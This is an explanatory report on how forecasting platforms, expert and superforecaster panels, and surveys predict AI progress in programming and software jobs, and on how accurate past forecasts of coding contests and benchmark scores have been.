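Manifold's copy of the question showed 2036 in April 2026. Part of the difference arises because Manifold displays the mean date, and a small chance of a date near 2100 makes the mean later without changing the median much. Only 23 people had traded in the market, so the rest of the difference could reflect the views of a few traders.

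Some forecasters also doubt that a system meeting the criteria would count as AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% in April 2026, with only seven traders. It resolves based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

### Forecasts of software developers' jobs

Metaculus launched its Labor Automation Forecasting Hub in April 2026 with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation. The Hub collects forecasts about US employment, wages and education. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) gave these forecasts on 18 October 2026 for the change in the number of software developers since 2025:

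| Year | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −5.4% | −1.1% | +2.7% | 38 |
| 2030 | −20.4% | −6.6% | +6.5% | 41 |
| 2035 | −31.1% | −11.0% | +6.2% | 56 |

The forecasters see a one-in-four chance that the number of developer jobs will have fallen by almost a third or more by 2035, and the same chance that it will have grown by more than 6%. They also disagree with each other more on this question than on any other on the Hub. Metaculus measures disagreement by how far the average forecaster's curve is from the combined one, and here the distance is 13.3% of the question's range, more than twice the typical figure across Metaculus.

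These forecasts resolve on job counts from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so they are about employment, not whether AI can do the work. Slow adoption or new demand for cheap software could keep the number of jobs up even if AI could do all of a developer's work. The number could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a recession.

Metaculus pays five Pro Forecasters, chosen for their strong records, to give reasons as well as numbers, and some of them make the same distinction. In Metaculus' *Software Developers*, Adonis da Silva finds it plausible that AI will be "awesome at software development in two years" without taking over all the roles. Nathan Metzger expects software development to lose jobs first, partly because he sees almost no chance of laws protecting it. Patrick Molgaard, whom Metaculus quotes in its introduction to the Hub, points out that the number of photographic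 process workers took five years to halve after 2010, even though their technology was already obsolete.

The wage forecasts also suggest that Metaculus forecasters expect developers to still have some value to employers. Their median forecast is that developers' hourly wage will rise 13% by 2035, compared with 3% for US employees overall. Fewer developers could well earn more each if AI makes them more productive.

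Metaculus forecasts have recently shifted toward earlier general AI but smaller job losses. At the Hub's launch, forecasters expected the three hardest-hit occupations, including software developers, to shrink by an average of 17.2% by 2035. By October, the average expected decline for the three hardest-hit occupations was about 11%, even though the forecast date for general AI had moved earlier since June. Different people answer the two sets of questions, so the same forecasters may not hold both views. Still, the divergence shows that the jobs forecast would be a misleading measure of what machines will be able to do.

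To estimate how much of the expected change comes from AI, Metaculus also asks about US employment if AI stops improving on benchmarks. Under that condition, the median forecast for all jobs in 2035 is a fall of 0.8%, compared with 3.3% without it. The gap suggests that further AI progress accounts for most of the expected decline, but the two questions had slightly different respondents, so Metaculus plans to compare answers from its Pro Forecasters. It hasn't asked this conditional question about developers alone.

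Traders on an older Manifold market, *Will the number of people employed as software developers in the US*, were more pessimistic about developer jobs. In April 2025, they gave a 50% chance that the number would fall by more than 15% between 2023 and 2028. The Hub's forecasters give only a 25% chance of a fall of at least 20% by 2030. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable because their starting years differ and the market had only 54 traders.

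Platforms also host questions about what developers think. In June 2026, the Metaculus estimate was that 17.8% of developers in 2026 would believe that AI will eventually fully replace human developers. This is a forecast of a poll result, so it could be right even if the developers turn out to be wrong.

### How much weight these forecasts deserve

The platforms' clearest advantage over surveys is that forecasters can update their answers often. A Metaculus user can revise a forecast within an hour of a new model's release, while ESPAI respondents can't change their answers after a wave closes. However, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight can also move after an impressive product launch that later turns out to mean little.

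Scoring is also an advantage, but mostly for questions that resolve soon. Metaculus reports that events happen roughly 70% of the time when its community gives them a 70% chance. It also acknowledges that the Hub's questions look further ahead than its usual ones and that past performance doesn't guarantee future results. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting in general. A person with an excellent record on elections and product releases can still be bad at predicting technology ten years out.

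Points for correctly answering a distant question may come too late to influence forecasters. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is scheduled to close in December 2199. If general AI arrives in 2045, a forecaster who correctly predicted this in 2026 will wait 19 years for her points. She has little reason to study robotics instead of copying the community prediction. If many people copy it, the prediction reflects much less independent judgement than the number of forecasters suggests.

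Nobody knows how representative the forecasters are. AI Impacts can compare its respondents with the full list of researchers it invited, but Metaculus has no such list because its forecasters find the questions themselves. People who expect AI to change everything soon are probably more likely to follow questions about it, which would make the forecast dates too early. Some sceptics may also take part to correct them, and the size of the bias is unknown.

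Narrow questions also often attract few forecasters. In June 2026, when about 1,900 people had answered the general AI question, Metaculus listed other AI questions with as few as three forecasters. A precise question about automated research is more useful than a vague one about general AI, but when few people answer it, one careless answer can move the predicted date by years.

AI forecasters might help with this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, but says researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to less traditional ones. It also says that human platforms cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that people game the resolution criteria. An AI system can answer a narrow question without waiting for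 a crowd. For automated AI research, an AI forecaster would be predicting progress in systems like itself, and would face the same shortage of resolved questions as human forecasters.

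## What do recruited panels of experts and superforecasters predict?

In spring 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave AI a 50% chance of reaching 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster put that date at 2028, and the median member of the public put it at 2037. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits and pays the participants, so even narrow questions get a few hundred answers, while similar questions on open platforms often get only a handful.

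### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies.

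The institute wanted experts whom policymakers would likely consult. It found computer scientists through citation counts and highly rated conference papers, and economists through their work on AI and an existing panel of prominent economists. For the industry group, it looked for people who had contributed to leading models or worked at AI companies that had raised a lot of money. Fewer than half of the experts are computer scientists or work in the industry, so many have probably never trained a large model. ESPAI, by contrast, surveys only people who publish AI research.

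Fewer than one in ten of the experts on the institute's lists took part. Recruitment was hardest from the industry list, where 57 of 1,640 people participated. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the invited experts but only 8% of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which many members worry about advanced AI, made up 14% of the invited group and 28% of respondents. The institute gave some answers more weight to correct for these differences, and its main results hardly changed. This is a useful check, but it can't show whether lab employees who agree to monthly surveys think like those who don't respond.

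Panelists get five or six questions about once a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the first survey for the first time, to see whether the same people had changed their minds. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, while members of the public get $8 per survey. Panelists can also win prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes per survey and the median superforecaster 90, compared with about 16 minutes for the whole of ESPAI.

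For most questions about a quantity, each panelist gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The institute compares the groups using the median of each group's middle estimates, so the "median expert" may be a different person on every question.

The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. But a quarter of the experts said 9% or less, and another quarter said 30% or more. Murphy and colleagues found that, across the questions, almost exactly half of the spread in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

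In the first three surveys, experts mostly expected faster progress than the public did. Superforecasters were close to the experts but slightly more cautious.

### Longer software tasks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The first two rows of the table come from that survey, and the other two come from a survey in late 2025.

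| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI reaches 80% success on tasks of 8 hours or more | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Entry-level share of new hires at 15 top technology companies in 2040 | 7.8% | 10% | – |
| Three companies with at most five full-time employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

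When the survey opened, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, so all three groups expected it to at least double by the end of the year. It doubled before the survey closed. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast for December and less than half an hour below the other two groups' forecasts.

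The experts' two forecasts imply that the horizon's growth will slow sharply after 2026. The horizon would double about every seven months as it rose from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December 2026, then only about every 39 months as it rose to 8 hours by the end of 2030. The superforecasters' answers imply a doubling time of about 20 months after 2026. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* uses a doubling time of four months for planning. At that pace, the horizon would grow from Mythos's 3.1 hours to 8 hours in under six months.

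Some experts may expect progress to slow that much, for example because investment falls sharply. Others may doubt that METR will have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon. But many people probably answered the two questions separately, without working out the growth rate their answers implied. 2030 is a natural answer for someone who means "a few years from now", so it isn't good evidence of a detailed theory of AI progress.

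Even an AI with an eight-hour horizon would not automate a programmer's whole job. LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes closer to that, because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

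The experts' date of 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing at some point this century, and they gave a 20% chance that it never does. A forecaster who gave both median answers would put the overall chance by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, or 60% overall (0.8 × 0.75), so this forecaster's overall chance would reach 50% between 2050 and 2065.

That is later than ESPAI's 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's comparison with top professionals makes its standard harder in one respect, and its panelists are different people. The wording may also matter. LEAP's question covers "every" occupation, and ESPAI respondents also give later dates when asked about whole occupations.

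### Hiring beginners

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) describes the survey of November and December 2025, which focused on how AI might affect its own development. Panelists forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, and the share of new hires at the 15 top technology companies with at most a year of experience. That share was 15% in 2019 and 2023 but had since dropped to 7%. The median expert expected it to stay near 7% through 2040, while superforecasters expected it to recover to 10%.

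These forecasts concern employers' decisions and cover everyone a technology company hires, including sales staff. They are for the share of new employees who are beginners, not the number, so 700 beginners among 10,000 new employees and 70 among 1,000 both count as 7%. If AI let companies do without most new programmers at every level of experience, total hiring could collapse and the panel's forecast could still come true.

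The median expert also forecast that the top AI companies' value per employee would rise about 40%, from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030. Value per employee depends on the stock market as well as on how much work AI can do, so this seemingly modest rise could still be consistent with AI taking over much of these companies' research in that period.

The question about tiny companies more directly tests how few people a valuable business needs. Contrary to the usual pattern, the public gave an earlier date than the experts. All three groups put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 5%.

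### The "rapid progress" scenario

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, finishes years of research in days or weeks, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. The scenarios cover what AI can do reliably for no more than a professional's salary, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

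The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues originally reported these figures as the chances that the world would most closely resemble each scenario, which the question had not asked for.

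Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that he'll win the election. Similarly, a panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 15% of her colleagues to vote for "rapid".

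titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, then worked through how far apart the answers could be. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She also thinks most of the panel would recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, but would wrongly call slower progress rapid 20% of the time. The chance that "rapid" wins the vote is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

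The share of votes is different again. Suppose she expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. Her average forecast for the share is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. That is also her best answer under LEAP's scoring, which penalises the square of the error. If the penalty were the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely result.

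Conversely, if a panelist with the same view of her colleagues answered 23%, she would be giving rapid progress less than a 5% chance. If she instead expected the panel to be unanimous and always right, an answer of 23% would mean a 23% chance.

Most panelists probably did not do this arithmetic. The scenario descriptions run to more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and titotal suspects that many people gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, has said he misread the question. The published 23% therefore probably averages answers to different questions, and nobody can convert it into the probability that experts give to rapid progress.

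The institute corrected the report by early December 2025. The report now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This wording matches the question, but it doesn't correct the answers of anyone who misunderstood the question.

The institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. It couldn't score a direct question in that case, but it can count votes. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, adds that even a stubborn panelist who would call any outcome "rapid" can usefully predict what everyone else will say. titotal accepts the need for scoring but objects that one number can't separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. Someone who answers 50% might think rapid progress has even odds, or might think the panel will vote at random.

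titotal's solution is to ask for each panelist's own probability first and then add a question about the vote. This would make the survey slightly longer, but readers would get the number most of them want and the institute would still have something to score.

Karger also argues that the mistake has little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the survey. The mistake matters more to anyone interested in automated programming, because it affected the only question in the first three surveys that described AI overtaking every software engineer.

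Readers could have learned little about engineers in particular even from a correct probability. A panelist who expects AI to outcompete all engineers by 2030 but to make little progress on cancer or novels could reasonably choose the moderate scenario.

Bouchard originally objected that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. People who expect AI to stall have no scenario to choose, and the high starting point might push everyone's forecasts upward. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" lets people choose "slow" for anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. This addresses the missing option, but testing whether the descriptions raised forecasts would require a second version of the question with a lower starting point.

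The institute has faced a similar complaint about a later survey, on when AI will beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the institute's blog post left out nuance from its full report. Good Judgment maintains the official list of superforecasters, so it has an interest in how they appear to compare with AI.

### Six years of progress in two

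ESPAI's question about an intelligence explosion covers technological progress in general, not just AI. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters to estimate the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

The study measures progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Suppose a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much as the old algorithms to reach a given performance. The old algorithms would need four times the old model's computing power to match the new model, so effective compute has grown fourfold.

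Because growth in effective compute compounds, tripling its pace cubes the yearly growth factor rather than tripling it. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, it would grow a millionfold in six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought the supply of computing power was unlikely to speed up much. They saw more room for a sudden acceleration in post-training.

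Participants then assumed that, by 2027, AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, from 20% to 20.5%. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. This is consistent with the gap shrinking from 12 percentage points to 2.5, though almost all of the change came from the superforecasters.

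It is odd that the experts barely moved. For any one consistent forecaster, the overall chance of the speed-up is an average of two chances:

P(speed-up) = P(speed-up if AI wins) × P(AI wins) + P(speed-up if AI loses) × P(AI loses)

If an expert gives the speed-up a 20% chance overall and a 20.5% chance if AI wins, she must either be nearly certain that AI will win or think that winning makes little difference to the speed-up. If she puts AI's chance of winning at 50%, for example, she must give the speed-up a 19.5% chance even if AI loses. Medians across experts don't have to follow this arithmetic, though, and some experts may have raised their estimates while others lowered theirs.

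The experts' forecasts changed much more when they assumed instead that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers. They then thought the speed-up more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts apparently see a big difference between beating researchers at month-long projects and replacing them. Similarly, ESPAI respondents expected the job of AI researcher to be automated later than any of the research tasks on their list.

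METR calls the results suggestive, and they don't support a much stronger conclusion. The median of eight experts' answers is halfway between the fourth and fifth when ranked, so one expert changing an answer could move it by several points. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. METR also found signs that some participants had misunderstood the acceleration described in the question.

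### Different reasons for similar numbers

In the pilot, the two groups ended up giving similar probabilities of a speed-up but had very different ideas of what it would mean. In their written explanations, experts generally took a threefold speed-up to imply AGI, which they expected to cause huge changes in energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI, and they doubted that even AGI would change energy use so quickly, because of physical limits and human intervention. When both groups assumed the speed-up had happened, their forecasts of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, still differed.

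Participants also had different reasons for dismissing the same evidence. Both groups thought it would mean little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. One participant thought superhuman coding was practically the default expectation, so a high score would be no surprise. Another expected developers to train their models to do well on the test, perhaps unintentionally, without making them better at other work. A third thought the test left out originality and long-range planning. Only the first seems confident that AI will soon be an excellent programmer.

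LEAP panelists also gave different reasons for their forecasts. Some thought high company valuations and the rush to build data centers signaled a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without more staff. On entry-level hiring, one forecaster thought companies could use contractors and AI tools in place of beginners, and others pointed to the wider economy. If interest rates fell and companies still hired few beginners, the forecasters who had blamed the economy would have to reconsider their reasoning, even if their forecasts had been accurate.

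Readers can't tell from the explanations which reasons produced a forecast, because panelists may choose a number first and justify it afterwards. The institute gives prizes for the best explanations and keeps its judging criteria secret so that panelists can't tailor their explanations to them. Superforecasters write the most, and 47% of their explanations are longer than 100 words, compared with 25% for experts. A collection of the longest and most detailed explanations would therefore overrepresent superforecasters, who were chosen for their forecasting records and mostly have no special knowledge of AI.

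## How accurate were the forecasts of programming contests and coding tests?

Forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve at programming contests and coding tests. Metaculus users expected the first AI gold medal at a leading contest about ten months later than it came. The median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, expected AI to take until 2030 to reach a score that a model reached soon after the survey closed. But people who forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right about a test of AI research and overestimated progress on a test of fixing software.

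Codeforces is a website that holds frequent programming contests and rates entrants. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the leading annual contest for school students, and about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The ICPC is a contest for university teams, and four teams win gold at its World Finals, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on one of Nvidia's models.

Contests are useful for checking forecasts because the organisers set the dates and rules beforehand, and people and AI systems attempt the same new problems. Medals also account for difficulty, because the cutoffs fall when hard problems lower everyone's scores. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) gives the cutoff for IOI gold as 438.3 points in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026. A forecast of gold therefore means roughly the same thing each year,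 unlike a forecast of a fixed score such as 400 points.

| What the forecast was about | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI gold medal at the IOI | Metaculus users, December 2024 | 25 February 2026 | 3 February 2025 |
| First AI gold medal at the IOI | Metaculus users, last forecast | 28 November 2025 | 3 February 2025 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2026 | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
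| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030 | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 33% | At least 33% |

### Gold medals

In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, the Metaculus user qumeric (2022) asked when an AI would first win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Only 41 people had made a forecast by the end. In December 2024, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance to a date before 26 March 2025 and a 25% chance to one after 4 October 2027. The question resolved earlier than most of them thought likely.

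That date needs explaining, because no AI won gold at the 2024 contest itself. OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal there and placed in the 49th percentile, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). In a February 2025 paper, quoted by a commenter on Manifold, OpenAI reported that its newer model o3 had achieved gold on the 2024 problems. Under the rules of a Manifold market with the same criteria, an AI can qualify on the most recent contest if the problems weren't in its training data. The 2025 contest hadn't happened yet, so o3's result probably settled the question.

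If winning a medal requires competing during the contest, AI reached the milestone later, in the summer of 2025, when an OpenAI system scored at gold level at the IOI, behind only five of the 330 human contestants. The last Metaculus median would still have been more than three months too late. But the 2025 contest falls well inside the range that forecasters thought most likely in December 2024, so on this reading they did reasonably well.

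AI systems did even better at later contests. OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, which would have put it first. Google's Gemini also reached gold level there, and Breuer (2025), writing for Google, reports that it solved a problem no university team could. Ginsburg reports that a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 IOI, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily, 2026) confirms that the best human score was 498.27, but the AI's score comes from its own developers.

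Results were similar for professionals at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, held each year in Tokyo. In 2025, an OpenAI model came second in the ten-hour heuristic contest, where programmers look for the best solution they can find to an open-ended problem. In 2026, OpenAI won both that contest and the one for exact algorithms. In the latter, its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Borys Minaiev, who works on OpenAI's reasoning models, said the system couldn't have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

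In October 2025, Metaculus's question on when an AI will solve over 80% of competition-level problems was still open, with a median forecast of 26 May 2027. OpenAI had already solved every ICPC problem. The two are compatible because the Metaculus question counts only the first attempt, while a contest system can write many solutions and choose which to submit, as OpenAI's 2025 IOI system did (The Decoder, 2025).

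Codeforces ratings would be a less reliable way to settle a forecast, because developers often calculate their models' ratings themselves. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* gives that model a rating of 3455. Google (2026) explains in its notes on method that it left OpenAI's GPT-5.2 out of the comparison because the connection kept timing out. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another language model, uses a simplified rating that assumes the model submits every solution at the start of the contest. People lose points for taking longer, so this assumption gives the model an advantage.

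### Hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI. The best model at the time solved none of the hard problems.

LEAP panelists forecast the best score on those hard problems between 20 November and 20 December 2025. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 solved 5 of the 15 problems, or 33%, in the set for the third quarter of 2025. The median expert had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. However, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

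Each of the 15 problems is worth almost seven percentage points, so the median forecast of 14% for 2026 meant solving about two. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the top four models had each solved one problem at the time of the survey, so the median forecast was only about one problem more than the best model had solved.

The same reader pointed out that the four models had together solved three different problems, and argued that GPT-5.2, which solved five, added only two to the total. That is true only if its five included all three of the earlier ones, and it could have added as many as five.

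Luck could also explain part of the result. A model with an independent 14% chance of solving each of 15 problems would solve five or more only about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test independently, the chance that at least one solved five or more would be nearly 40%.

This only partly excuses the forecasters, because they knew they were predicting the best score by any model. The benchmark's organisers also keep adding new problems, which gives models more chances to do well on an easy set. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher even if models do worse on later problems. Good forecasters should have raised their estimates to allow for this.

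Some developers don't publish results for the hard problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for example, gives scores only for the easy and medium ones. In September, Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.5% on the original LiveCodeBench, but that is a different set of problems from LiveCodeBench Pro, so the score doesn't settle the LEAP question. The contest results from the summer of 2026 are better evidence that the best systems can now solve more than a third of such hard problems.

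### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked people to forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter. The respondents expected fast progress, and half thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030.

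Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
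| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench is the closest of these to an AI researcher's work. METR built it from seven problems, such as making code run faster or fine-tuning a small language model. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code METR supplies, and 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. The median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours, and an expert at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. The forecast of 1.1 therefore meant AI would soon beat most of the experts METR had tested.

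The near-perfect match between forecast and result is partly luck, though. The question covered all seven problems, but the result is Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five. Its average over all seven would have been 0.95 if it had scored 0.5 on each of the other two, or 1.21 if it had scored 1.4 on each. Epoch AI also thinks some untested models might have beaten Gemini.

A small Manifold market on the same question was less stable. The favourite was a score between 0.8 and 1.0 when two people had traded, and between 1.2 and 1.4 when four had. The range that includes 1.13 had a 19% chance both times.

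The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because two errors cancelled out, which makes its accuracy less impressive. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%, far above the previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

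Forecasters did worst on Cybench, where they underestimated the best score by 20 points. Some expected companies not to publish high scores, since these could suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks. AI Digest had also told forecasters that the best score so far was 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1.

The survey also asked for 80% intervals, which should contain the result about 80% of the time. Of the valid intervals, 87% contained the result for RE-Bench and 70% contained the result for Cybench. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% contained the result, even though it was seven points below the median forecast.

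Some prominent forecasters overestimated AI's progress on individual tests. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* scores members of the organization's staff, some of whom worked on the AI 2027 scenario. Jonas Vollmer finished tenth of 413, but his worst result relative to others was on SWE-bench Verified, where he overestimated progress. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen overestimated progress on RE-Bench.

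### When the test is wrong

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. An AI system changes the code to fix each problem, and automated tests check whether the change works. Professional developers checked the problems, but some tests still reject correct solutions.

Epoch AI doubted that such flaws explained why the top score was only about 81%. It cited estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors, and found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

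A later audit makes the flaws look more serious. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed had faulty tests, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, below the median forecast of 88%, however good it was at programming.

Flaws can also raise scores. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and a model that has memorized the accepted solution can pass a test that would reject a different correct one. This might explain how models together solved 87% of the problems. The final score of 80.9% could therefore understate or overstate skill, so it isn't clear that the forecasters were too optimistic about what AI could do.

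The size of the error also depends on which leaderboard is used. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, shows a chart from SWE-bench's own leaderboard in which the best model scores 76.8%. If AI Digest had used that score, its respondents would have been off by 11 points instead of seven.

### The 2022 tournament

Panels chosen for their expertise or forecasting record underestimated AI by more. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on threats to humanity. In September 2025, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved.

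Four of the questions were about AI. Three covered its performance on the tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
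|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models raised all the scores, so the four mistakes aren't independent. Still, to be consistent, a forecaster who gave the superforecasters' four answers would have to give at most a 2.3% chance to all four events happening. The superforecasters either failed to foresee rapid progress in language models or thought it very unlikely.

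General caution about new technology doesn't explain the errors, because the same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen. It cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual participants did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the rule. Most of the questions were about subjects other than AI, such as weapons and energy, so the comparison doesn't show that extending trends is the best way to forecast AI.

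### From contests to occupations

If machines master programming contests some years earlier than forecast, forecasts about programmers' jobs shouldn't automatically move earlier by the same number of years. Suppose a forecaster expects machines to master contest problems by 2030 and to learn to work out what customers need by 2050, and thinks a programmer's job requires both. If machines master contests in 2025, she can still forecast 2050 for the job, because it also requires the harder skill. She should choose an earlier date only if the early success also makes her expect that skill sooner.

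Contest success is probably some evidence of other skills, since the same models do both kinds of work. OpenAI used general reasoning models at the 2025 IOI, with only a light system to select answers. OpenAI's result is better evidence of broad ability than the 2026 Nemotron result, because Nvidia's team built the Nemotron system specifically for the contest.

But contest programming is very different from commercial programming. A contest problem takes hours at most, has exact requirements, and is graded automatically. Przemysław Dębiak, who beat OpenAI's model at the 2025 AtCoder heuristic final, describes the site's algorithm problems as requiring a great deal of thought but relatively easy to implement. Commercial programming often involves simple ideas that are hard to implement because the code has to fit in with old systems and a customer's changing demands.

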